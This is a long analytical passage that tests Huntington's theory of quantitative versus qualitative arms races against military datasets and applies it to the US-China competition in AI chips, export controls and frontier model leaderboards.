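Counts of soldiers can be even more misleading. In earlier work, Hariri and Wingender found that among states with the same military spending, those with more advanced weapons tended to have fewer soldiers. A state that is modernising quickly may therefore appear to be disarming.

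Horn's 1987 dissertation, *Arms races and the international system*, developed a model with several kinds of arms race, each of which could have its own pattern of spending. Horn's test found only a moderate link between arms races and war. But the test still relied on spending, and a similar rise in spending can pay for more ships or for better ones.

Spending figures also have more ordinary faults. Gannon (2021), in *Use Their Force*, points out that governments define military spending differently, and only some include pensions and research. Exchange rates are a poor guide to what money buys at home. During the Cold War, West Germany's internal figures differed from those it gave to NATO. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which publishes one of the most widely used series, advises researchers to compare a country only with itself over time.

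Diehl came to share some of these doubts. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) called for less reliance on spending data, more attention to minor powers, and tests that include other possible causes of war. They also asked whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious.

### Datasets that record the weapons

Navies are the easiest forces to study over long periods, because ships are large and governments have kept good records of them. George Modelski and William Thompson published counts of warships from 1494 to 1993 in *Seapower in Global Politics* (1988). They counted only one or two types of ship at a time and changed the type as technology changed, which avoids treating an obsolete ship as equal to a modern one. But the counts cover only the great powers, and the figures for the last five years are estimates from building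 plans known in 1988.

*Power at Sea* (Crisher and Souva 2014) covers 73 countries from 1865 to 2011 and measures a navy by the total tonnage of its main warships. It divides these years into four periods, beginning in 1865, 1880, 1906 and 1947. A new period begins when the previously dominant type of warship no longer dominates. The minimum requirements for counting a ship also change. Before 1880 any warship of at least 1,000 tons counted, but from 1880 to 1905 a ship needed at least 2,000 tons and a main gun of 5 inches or more.

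These periods are a rough guide to the type of race, because only the boundary at 1906 falls within any of the naval races after 1880. By that standard, the Anglo-German race involved a new generation of ships and the other five did not. Only one of those five, the race between the United States and Japan, ended in war. The editors of the 1987 reprint, however, saw new technology in three of those five.

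Tonnage also hides most of the effect of a new generation of ships. The *Dreadnought* was only slightly heavier than the battleship before it, and the older ships still count toward the total after 1906. In 1908 Britain led Germany by 2.4 to 1 in older battleships but only 1.3 to 1 in dreadnoughts. If all the older battleships weighed the same, Britain's lead in the combined tonnage of both types would have been about 2.1 to 1, so its much smaller lead in dreadnoughts would hardly show. Crisher and Souva themselves warn that tonnage cannot show whether one navy is better than another of the same size.

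An update of their data, *Power at sea 2.0* (2026), extends the series to 2025 and adds twenty new variables, so researchers can compare several measures of naval power and fleet make-up. The paper uses the data to examine recent naval build-ups in Asia but does not compare types of arms race.

The political scientist Mihalka used counts of Arab and Israeli combat aircraft from 1949 to 1968 in a Richardson-type model. The choice of aircraft followed Huntington's view that rivals concentrate on one decisive type of force. Rattinger, who also studied arms races in the Middle East, called this measurement highly innovative but thought Mihalka had misinterpreted the results. But counting aircraft gives an old fighter the same weight as a new one.

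*Command of the skies* (Saunders and Souva, 2020) records the number and type of each country's fighter and attack aircraft, along with their weapons, electronics, speed, manoeuvrability and stealth. These data are close to what a test of Huntington's argument needs, but they begin in 1973, after all but one of the races on his list had ended.

Gannon's data have the same problem. They come from the *Military Balance*, an annual survey by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, and cover 173 countries from 1970 to 2014. Half of the countries have data for at least 95 percent of those years. Gannon catalogued more than 18,000 types of equipment, so a researcher can see which models of tank a country had and how many of each, and can use a weapon's age as a measure of its quality. The American weapons in the 1991 Gulf War, for instance, had entered service in 1974 on average, and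 the Iraqi ones in 1962. But age is a crude measure, since a new model may be only slightly better than the last.

Other researchers combine numbers and quality in one score. Souva has built a general measure of military power that gives more weight to better forces. The Military Equipment Index, described by the Modern War Institute at West Point, multiplies the number of each weapon by a weight for its type and generation. Such scores are useful for judging who is stronger, but they can hide whether a country added weapons or improved them. Suppose an old fighter has a weight of 1 and a new one a weight of 2. An air force with 100 old fighters can raise its score from 100 to 160 by buying 60 more of them, or by replacing all of them with 80 new ones. Huntington would call the first change expansion and the second innovation.

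Hariri and Wingender's dataset comes closest to recording innovation directly. For 1816 to 2023, it gives the year each state adopted each of 29 land and air weapons, from flintlock muskets to armed drones. An improved weapon counts as a new technology if it was substantially better by an objective standard, such as range, reliability or rate of fire, and then came into widespread use. The breech-loading rifle qualifies because soldiers could fire it three to five times as fast as a muzzle-loader and reload it lying down.

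Most importantly, these data leave out warships and ballistic missiles, and therefore eight of Huntington's thirteen races. They also record only whether a state had a weapon, not how many it had. Hariri and Wingender reply that armies replace old weapons quickly once they start. Russia adopted a new magazine rifle in 1891 and had two million of them within five years. That is less reassuring for expensive weapons such as tanks and aircraft, and data that don't record quantities still can't show a race in numbers.

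### Evidence on parts of the argument

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have directly tested whether races in numbers lead to war more often than races in technology, though some of Hariri and Wingender's results are relevant to parts of Huntington's argument.

The results support Huntington's claim that rivals copy each other's inventions. States adopted a new weapon about three years sooner if a neighbour had adopted it within ten years of its first appearance. This estimate compares each state with itself over time, so lasting differences between states, such as wealth, do not explain it. But copying was slower than Huntington's nuclear examples suggest. On average, even the leading military powers adopted new weapons five to ten years after the first user.

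A lead of that length can matter in a war. Hariri and Wingender examined 103 wars between states and compared how many of the 29 technologies each side had or had surpassed. States that started a war won 89 percent of the time when they had more advanced weapons than their opponent, and 50 percent of the time when they had less advanced ones. The 39-point difference shrinks to between 22 and 34 points when they allow for other advantages, such as greater resources. Many of these wars were between very unequal states, so the figures may exaggerate what a lead is worth between close rivals. Hariri and Wingender leave open whether the weapons caused the victories. Still, the result fits the worry that a temporary lead in technology can tempt a state to fight before it loses that lead.

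### How to test the claim properly

A better test would follow pairs of rival states year by year instead of giving each race a single label. Britain and Germany would then count as competing in numbers in the years before 1906, and the bias from short races would largely disappear. Researchers should choose the pairs by their disputes, before looking at how the states armed. Otherwise they will tend to include the build-ups that became famous because a war followed.

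The test would also need a fixed rule for what counts as a new generation of weapons. A type might qualify if it at least doubled some important measure of performance, such as range, rate of fire or the number of heavy guns, and if half of the major powers ordered it within ten years. The exact thresholds matter less than setting them in advance. Specialists could apply the rule from technical descriptions, without knowing which rivalry a weapon belonged to or how that rivalry ended.

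For each year, the researchers would record how fast each side's numbers were growing and how long it had been since the last new generation of weapons. If Huntington is right, the risk of war should be low soon after a new generation appears and rise as the rivals keep building the same weapons. But if an invention could be decisive, models of preventive war predict that the risk will be highest just before one side gets the new weapon, or while only that side has it. The researchers should therefore also record how much of its force a state could replace in the first year, because slow production makes a decisive lead less likely.

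The main outcome would be a war between the two states within five years. Sample found that many disputes earlier researchers had counted as arms races without escalation were between countries that went to war within five years, so a shorter period would miss those wars. The researchers should also record arms agreements and races that faded away, because Huntington claimed in his summary only that races in numbers are more likely to reach a definite end. They should count each world war as one event and repeat the analysis without it. Sample found that removing disputed cases from the world wars made little difference to the general link between arming and war. Judging by the thirteen races, a comparison of types would probably be less robust.

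The comparison should first control for territorial disputes, earlier crises, alliances and nuclear weapons, but not for parity or the cost of the race. Huntington thought the type of race affects the risk of war through parity and cost, so controlling for them would remove the effect the test is meant to measure. A second analysis could control for them to see whether they explain any difference in risk between the types of race.

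It is harder to rule out that governments race in numbers because they already expect a war. Researchers could reduce this problem by studying rivals who had no part in an invention but had to respond to it. For example, they could compare the risk of war between naval rivals other than Britain before and after the *Dreadnought*. But there have been few such inventions, and the *Dreadnought* came only eight years before a world war.

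Historians would also have to check the records in each case to find out whether each government was arming because of the other. Nioutsikos, in research on Greece and Turkey, argues that statistics alone cannot separate arms races from other build-ups that happen at the same time.

Even a well-designed test may have too few cases. If 40 percent of races in numbers and 20 percent of races in technology ended in war, researchers would need about 160 independent races to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 significance level. If the true rates were as far apart as those in the 1987 table, they would still need about 26, twice as many as Huntington listed. Races between smaller states could add cases, but many of these states buy their weapons abroad, so whether a new weapon makes the rivals more equal or favours one of them may depend on whom the supplier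 sells to.

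## AI chips and data centres: the part of the competition that can be counted

AI models go out of date within months, but the chips that train and run them are physical objects. Companies must buy them, install them in data centres and supply them with electricity, so outsiders can estimate how many each country has. This part of the competition looks like a race in numbers. The United States is far ahead of China, and since 2022 the American government has tried to preserve that lead by restricting the chips that Chinese companies can buy, make and rent.

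### How to count compute

The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In *AI Chip Owners*, the research organisation Epoch AI converts other chips to this unit by comparing how many simple calculations each type can do per second at full speed. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

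At the start of 2026, the world's AI computing capacity equalled that of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Stanford HAI (2026) puts the total at 17.1 million and says it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship the equivalent of about 23 million H100s in 2026, more than the whole world had when the year began.

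Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives these growth rates:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times |
| Compute used to train a leading language model | 5 times |
| Cost of training it | 3.5 times |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times |

When sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold each year, the latest twelve months account for 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold. A country's existing stock of AI chips therefore matters much less than Country A's inherited fleet did in the shipbuilding example, and the country's position depends mainly on how many chips it is getting now.

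Analysts can also count electricity or money, but both measures make a country with inefficient chips look stronger than it is. The Chinese company Huawei has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site cost about $6.4 billion and its computing equipment can draw 170 megawatts. The largest data centres draw about a gigawatt, so Horinger has roughly a sixth of their power. But it has only about 81,000 H100-equivalents, while the largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has 1.5 million. Horinger has 5 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, or 7 percent by another of Epoch AI's estimates.

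Larger sites are coming. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. As recently as April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the largest AI supercomputer might need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts by 2030, and that power would be the main limit on growth.

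Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These shares don't show what the chips are used for. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They rent some of it to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which own few chips themselves, and use some to choose advertisements and rank posts. The companies do not publish how much goes to each use, so the purpose of these chips is harder to determine than that of battleships, which were all built for fighting.

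### What compute buys

Developers use compute to train better models, run more copies of existing ones, and run research experiments. The same chips can do any of these, but not all at once.

The largest training run whose size is publicly known took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, according to Epoch AI. It produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second at the precision commonly used for training. If it reaches 35 percent of that speed in practice, the run would need about 45,000 H100s for a year. Colossus 2 could do it in eleven days, while Horinger would need nearly seven months.

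Training runs have also been getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI expects them to stop lengthening at around nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. The leading developers may reach that limit in about 2027. After that, training compute can grow only if developers use more chips or better ones.

The second use matters because a trained model can work as an agent, carrying out long tasks on its own, and one developer can run millions of copies at once. The number of copies is roughly

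copies = chips × calculations per chip per second ÷ (calculations per token × tokens per second)

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Suppose a model uses 200 billion of its weights for each token, with about two calculations per weight, or 400 billion per token. An H100 chip can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second of the simpler kind used to run a model. If it runs at a tenth of that speed, it produces 500 tokens a second. A copy of the model that writes 50 tokens a second, far faster than any person, then needs a tenth of a chip.

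| Stock of chips | H100-equivalents | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 81,000 | 810,000 |
| Huawei's 2026 production | 880,000 | 8.8 million |
| Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 15 million |
| Nvidia's 2026 production | 23 million | 230 million |

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If a model used twice as many weights per token, the same chips could run only half as many copies. Memory can matter even more. An agent on a long task keeps a record of its work so far, and the chip has to read that record again for every token. If the record takes up 20 gigabytes and a copy writes 50 tokens a second, the chip has to read 1,000 gigabytes a second for that copy. An H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can run only three copies instead of ten, and Colossus 2 can run only about five million. This is why SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, treats running agents as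 a problem for the whole system of memory and connections.

The comparison between the two countries depends on the measure. Huawei's 2026 production is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in calculations per second. Based on Epoch AI's figures for the memory speed of Huawei's chips and its estimates of how many of each type Huawei will make, those chips could together read about 3.9 million terabytes per second. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips could read 47 million if they were all as fast as its current B300. Huawei therefore reaches about 8 percent of Nvidia's total in memory speed, so China is less far behind in running agents than in training models, though still very far behind.

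According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Counting chips therefore understates how quickly the potential number of agents is growing.

Experiments are the third use, and Epoch AI describes them as essential to further progress. A developer can test a new method on a model much smaller than the one it plans to release. A trial one hundredth the size of the Grok 4 run would take 450 H100s for a year. Colossus 2 could complete nine such trials a day and Horinger one every two days. So a country with more chips can find better methods sooner, even if its researchers are no more skilled.

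### Dividing progress between compute and methods

If better methods mattered much more than compute, a count of chips would be a poor guide to who is ahead. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, training data and date. They estimated that better methods had halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, but that growth in compute had contributed more, accounting for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement.

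Ho and colleagues assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for small and large models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The earlier work implied that better methods had made training about 22,000 times as efficient. Gundlach's team trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another factor of ten.

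Gundlach and colleagues then repeated some of the tests at several sizes. Most of the missing gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute. Once they allowed for this, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

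This affects Huntington's claim that inventions level the rivals. Suppose Country A trains with 10²⁶ calculations and Country B with 10²⁵, and both adopt a new method. If the method makes training four times as efficient for both, A keeps its tenfold advantage. But if it makes training four times as efficient at B's scale and eight times at A's, A has the equivalent of 8 × 10²⁶ calculations with the old method and B has 4 × 10²⁵. A's advantage then doubles to twentyfold, even though B has copied the method perfectly. B's researchers may also fail to find such methods themselves, because the benefits hardly show in small experiments.

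The evidence that gains from new AI methods depend on scale comes mostly from one innovation, the transformer, which dates from 2017. Gundlach and colleagues found little such dependence for many other innovations. It is still unclear whether gains from the methods of 2026 depend on scale.

Mertens and colleagues (2026) compared developers in *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Among the best models, differences in training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance. Among weaker models, methods mattered much more, and a single company could release two models that differed more than fortyfold in compute efficiency. A developer with few chips can therefore do well with small models but will struggle to match the largest ones.

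The 80 to 90 percent figure probably overstates compute's contribution. Companies that can afford the most chips can also afford the best researchers and data, and a statistical comparison cannot fully separate their effects. But some of the gains attributed to better methods are also due to compute, since developers need chips to run the experiments that produce those methods.

Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one, weakens the link between a country's own chips and its models, because the developer gets some of the benefit of compute that a rival paid for. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026) reports that Chinese developers are using distillation more widely, and that this could undercut the American chip restrictions.

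AI chips are more like the shipyards than the ships. A new model makes the previous model obsolete, and the company then uses the same chips to train the next one.

### Who bears the cost

Huntington expected governments to stir up hostility towards a rival to justify the cost of a race in numbers. The build-up of AI chips is expensive. In 2026 Epoch AI put capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

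If American companies did all of this capital spending, it would equal about 3 percent of American output, close to what the country now spends on defence. In the 1950s defence took around 10 percent. The computing power sold grows 2.5 times a year, and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much as the year before, so spending on chips must be growing by about two-thirds a year. Two more years at that rate would bring AI investment to about $2.8 trillion, or 9 percent of American output. Epoch AI thinks that speeding up the production of compute would require dramatic economic changes.

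So far companies have paid for the chips and data centres with revenue, investors' money and loans, and they expect to earn a profit. No government has had to raise taxes or lengthen military service, as the German and French governments did before 1914. The burden Huntington described falls on people who have no choice about it, whereas investors in AI companies can sell their shares.

AI's demand for electricity may raise its price for people who have nothing to do with AI. The stock of AI chips in early 2026, equivalent to 15 million H100s, needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Cooling and other equipment roughly double that. Running the whole stock all year would use about 175 terawatt-hours, or 0.6 percent of the world's electricity. The United States, with 72 percent of the chips, would use about 3 percent of its electricity on them. The stock has grown a great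 deal since early 2026.

The cost falls mostly on the regions where the data centres are. PJM runs the electricity grid for thirteen American states and Washington, DC. In 2025 its independent market monitor estimated that data centres had added $9.3 billion to what customers would pay in 2025-26 to make sure there were enough power stations. That is about $140 per person in the region. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition to data centres, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025.

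This is a public burden, but it does not work as Huntington expected. People who object to a data centre are angry with the company that wants to build it or the officials who approved it, and they want fewer data centres. They resemble the French voters who moved to the left in 1914 after France returned to three years' military service. Local opposition is more likely to slow the build-up than to push the United States towards conflict with China.

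The mechanism could still appear if investors lost confidence and the American government took over the spending. The government would then have to justify the cost to taxpayers, and rivalry with China would be the obvious reason to give. Chinese companies may need government money sooner, because to match American compute they would have to spend more per calculation while earning much less. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B300 delivers about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar as the best Huawei chip.

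### Export controls

Britain could not stop German shipyards from building battleships, so it had to outbuild them. The United States has more control over how many AI chips China gets, because the best ones depend on American designs and on machines that the United States and its allies control. With export controls, the United States is trying to win a race in numbers by holding down China's total as well as raising its own.

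The American export controls, which began in October 2022, stop American companies from selling their most powerful chips to China without a licence. They also restrict the machines and memory that China needs to make its own chips. Epoch AI expects that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, won't be able to print circuits finer than the 5-nanometre class until at least the end of the decade, which leaves Nvidia able to fit about twice as many transistors as Huawei into the same area.

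The immediate shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip fast enough to keep it busy. Huawei stockpiled foreign memory but will probably run out in 2026. With Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could make that year, it would reach only 11 percent.

The American government has not been consistent. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China under certain conditions. The bureau's head said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) objected that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100,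 and China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so sales on that scale would have more than doubled its stock. Because most of the world's chips are new, one year of open sales could undo much of the effect of several years of controls.

Companies also evaded the rules. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Trade records suggest Malaysia as one likely route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

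Renting left a larger gap in the export rules. Since November 2023, American rules have required a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) explains. But a Chinese developer could still rent time on chips that a Malaysian or Singaporean company owned and kept outside China.

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap by stopping companies from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements" in third countries (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

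The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. On the earlier assumptions, 760 chips would take sixty years to repeat the Grok 4 training run, but they could run 7,600 copies of a model. The rule therefore prevents a Chinese developer from renting enough chips at one site to train a leading model, but still allows ordinary business use.

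A developer might try to rent just under the limit at many sites. This is less useful for training, because the chips in a large training run must constantly exchange results, and the rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. Running copies of a model is easier to split up, because each copy can work separately.

The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they file monthly reports, and it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

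The rule was about two weeks old in early December 2026, so the evidence of its effect is mostly about companies' plans. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. A company that wants the rule relaxed has some reason to exaggerate, but an earlier case is consistent with Moonshot's forecast. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had to delay its next model because it was training on Huawei chips.

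The rule has also affected companies in other countries. Since it appeared, companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of later work by the same research firm. Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. The summary also mentions that Chinese developers could adapt by training their models at home and running them overseas. That would leave the scarcest chips in China for training, the work that the rule affects most.

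The controls have clearly reduced the number of chips in China, but it is harder to say by how much, because Chinese AI companies earn far less than American ones and would probably have bought fewer chips anyway. The controls have also given Huawei a protected market at home and the Chinese government a strong reason to pay for independence. Epoch AI projects that this will not close the gap before 2030, but Huawei plans to begin stacking circuits on top of each other that year, which could partly make up for its manufacturer's weakness.

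Limiting a rival's numbers may bring back the danger that Huntington saw in a race in numbers, since the rival can expect to stay behind. In Powell's model of preventive war, the danger is greatest when the balance shifts suddenly and a war would destroy little. The balance in compute is shifting gradually, and neither government yet knows how much military strength a given number of chips provides. A war would also do great damage to the competition itself, because one Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in AI data centres and fighting over Taiwan could cut off everyone's supply. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. If China became able to make its own advanced chips, it would have less to lose from such a war.

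## How long a lead in AI models lasts

The United States has kept its lead in AI chips for years, but a single AI model seldom stays the best for more than a few weeks. On 28 October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then open only to selected users, took first place on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Twelve days later Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2, which was first by 17 November, ahead of OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra. Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day. Artificial Analysis (2026) found it slightly better than Carbon, but it ranked third.

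### First place on one index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In June 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched OpenAI's o3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025). xAI's Grok 4 passed both in July, OpenAI's GPT-5 took the lead in August and Google's Gemini 3 Pro took it in November. At the start of 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led by one point. Anthropic then led for two weeks in February, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported, before Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro moved four points ahead.

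The table shows the periods in first place with a clear start and end. Most of the dates are release dates, so the figures may be a few days out.

| In first place | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (Grok 4) | 9 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 29 |
| OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.1) | 7 August 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 103 |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6) | 5 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 14 |
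| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1) | 28 May 2026 | 9 September 2026 | 104 |
| Google (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 28 October 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 12 |

A company can lead for much longer than any of its models. Anthropic led for 104 days in the summer of 2026, but it took four models. The first, Opus 4.8, led for only about a week, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*. The last, Fable 5.1, led alone for eight days before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched it.

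A company can also recover quickly. On 3 September 2026 Google's best model was in tenth place, and Google had still not released the flagship it had promised for June. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) quotes Meta's chief AI officer mockingly asking "gemini who?" Google was first again eight weeks later. This closely resembles Huntington's series of hundred-yard dashes, in which the loser of one race can win the next.

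The ranking exaggerates the turnover somewhat, because first place often depends on one point. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives scores of 61 for Opus 5 and 60 for Fable 5. Artificial Analysis also keeps changing its tests. A new version cut the top score from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. After another revision in September 2026, the leading models scored 53, less than Opus 5 had scored in the summer. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka therefore warns against comparing scores from different versions.

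### How far Chinese and open-weight models trail

Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. For each day, Epoch AI measured how long ago the leading American model had been no more than one point better than that day's best Chinese model. This gap averaged seven months up to the end of 2025, and ranged from four to fourteen. The longest gap was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

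For open-weight models, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026. This is shorter than the lag for Chinese models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, partly because Epoch AI used a more generous rule. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. When it required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not release all their best models.

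CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026, was about eight months behind. CAISI gives each model an ability a and each task a difficulty d, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

It then finds the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. On its published scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260. That means GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of tasks hard enough for DeepSeek V4 Pro to solve only half.

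CAISI's margin of error for DeepSeek's score is 28 points either way. American models had gained about 460 points in eight months, so 28 points is about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests affects the estimated lead far more. DeepSeek's own results put its model level with American models that were about two months old. DeepSeek's model scored 97 percent on a competition mathematics test, compared with 100 for GPT-5.5, but on a private programming test written by CAISI it scored 44 percent, compared with 78.

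In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to an American model from six months earlier, and similar in hacking skills to one from four months earlier.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July. It came third on Artificial Analysis's index, and coverage such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the gap had closed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), found a lag of about a month and a half on Artificial Analysis's index and about five months on Epoch AI's. Artificial Analysis gives more weight to coding and agent tasks, which Moonshot had emphasised in its own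 tests.

British and American government testers found a clear gap in hacking ability between Kimi K3 and the strongest American models. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models had to write programs that exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. Kimi K3's overall hacking score is less certain than the other models' scores because it came from this one set of tests.

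| Estimate by | Behind the leaders | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, average | 2023 to 2025 | 7 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, average | January to May 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.5 or 5 |

On this evidence, Chinese models were most plausibly four to eight months behind American ones in mid-2026. The estimates for single models show the gap near its smallest, because testers measured it soon after a Chinese release. The gap widens each time an American company releases a better model, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all done since July.

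### Why months and points can disagree

The faster the leading models improve, the more points a follower trails by for the same lag in months. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. A follower seven months behind would trail by 3.5 points at the slower rate and 8 points at the faster one. The blogger Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put Kimi K3 about six months behind and added that "the months are denser now."

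The lag also depends on whether it is measured backwards or forwards. The usual figure is the time since the leaders were at the follower's present level. A government that wants to know how long a lead will last needs the time until the follower reaches the leaders' present level, which is longer if the follower improves more slowly than the leaders did. Scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview eight and a half to eleven months after its launch in April 2026.

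### How followers catch up

Much of what a follower needs is public. Google's researchers, for example, published the design of the transformer. Even when a company keeps its method secret, rivals can learn from its new model that a result is possible and roughly where to look.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. After its Llama 4 model disappointed in 2025, Meta set up a new laboratory and hired researchers from rivals. Its Muse Spark model of April 2026 scored less than 3 points below the best earlier model on Epoch AI's index, a gap equal to about two months' progress. Meta also spent heavily on chips, so the new staff were not the only reason for the improvement.

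Followers can also train a model of a given quality with much less compute than the leader used. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4 six and a half months after Grok 4's release, although by Epoch AI's estimates its training took only about 1/86 as much compute. Earlier research suggested that better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, which would explain less than a twofold reduction over that period. Grok 4 may have been unusually inefficient, and Moonshot may have benefited from other companies' models.

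One way to benefit from a stronger model is distillation. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts. This is much cheaper than working out by trial and error how to get good answers.

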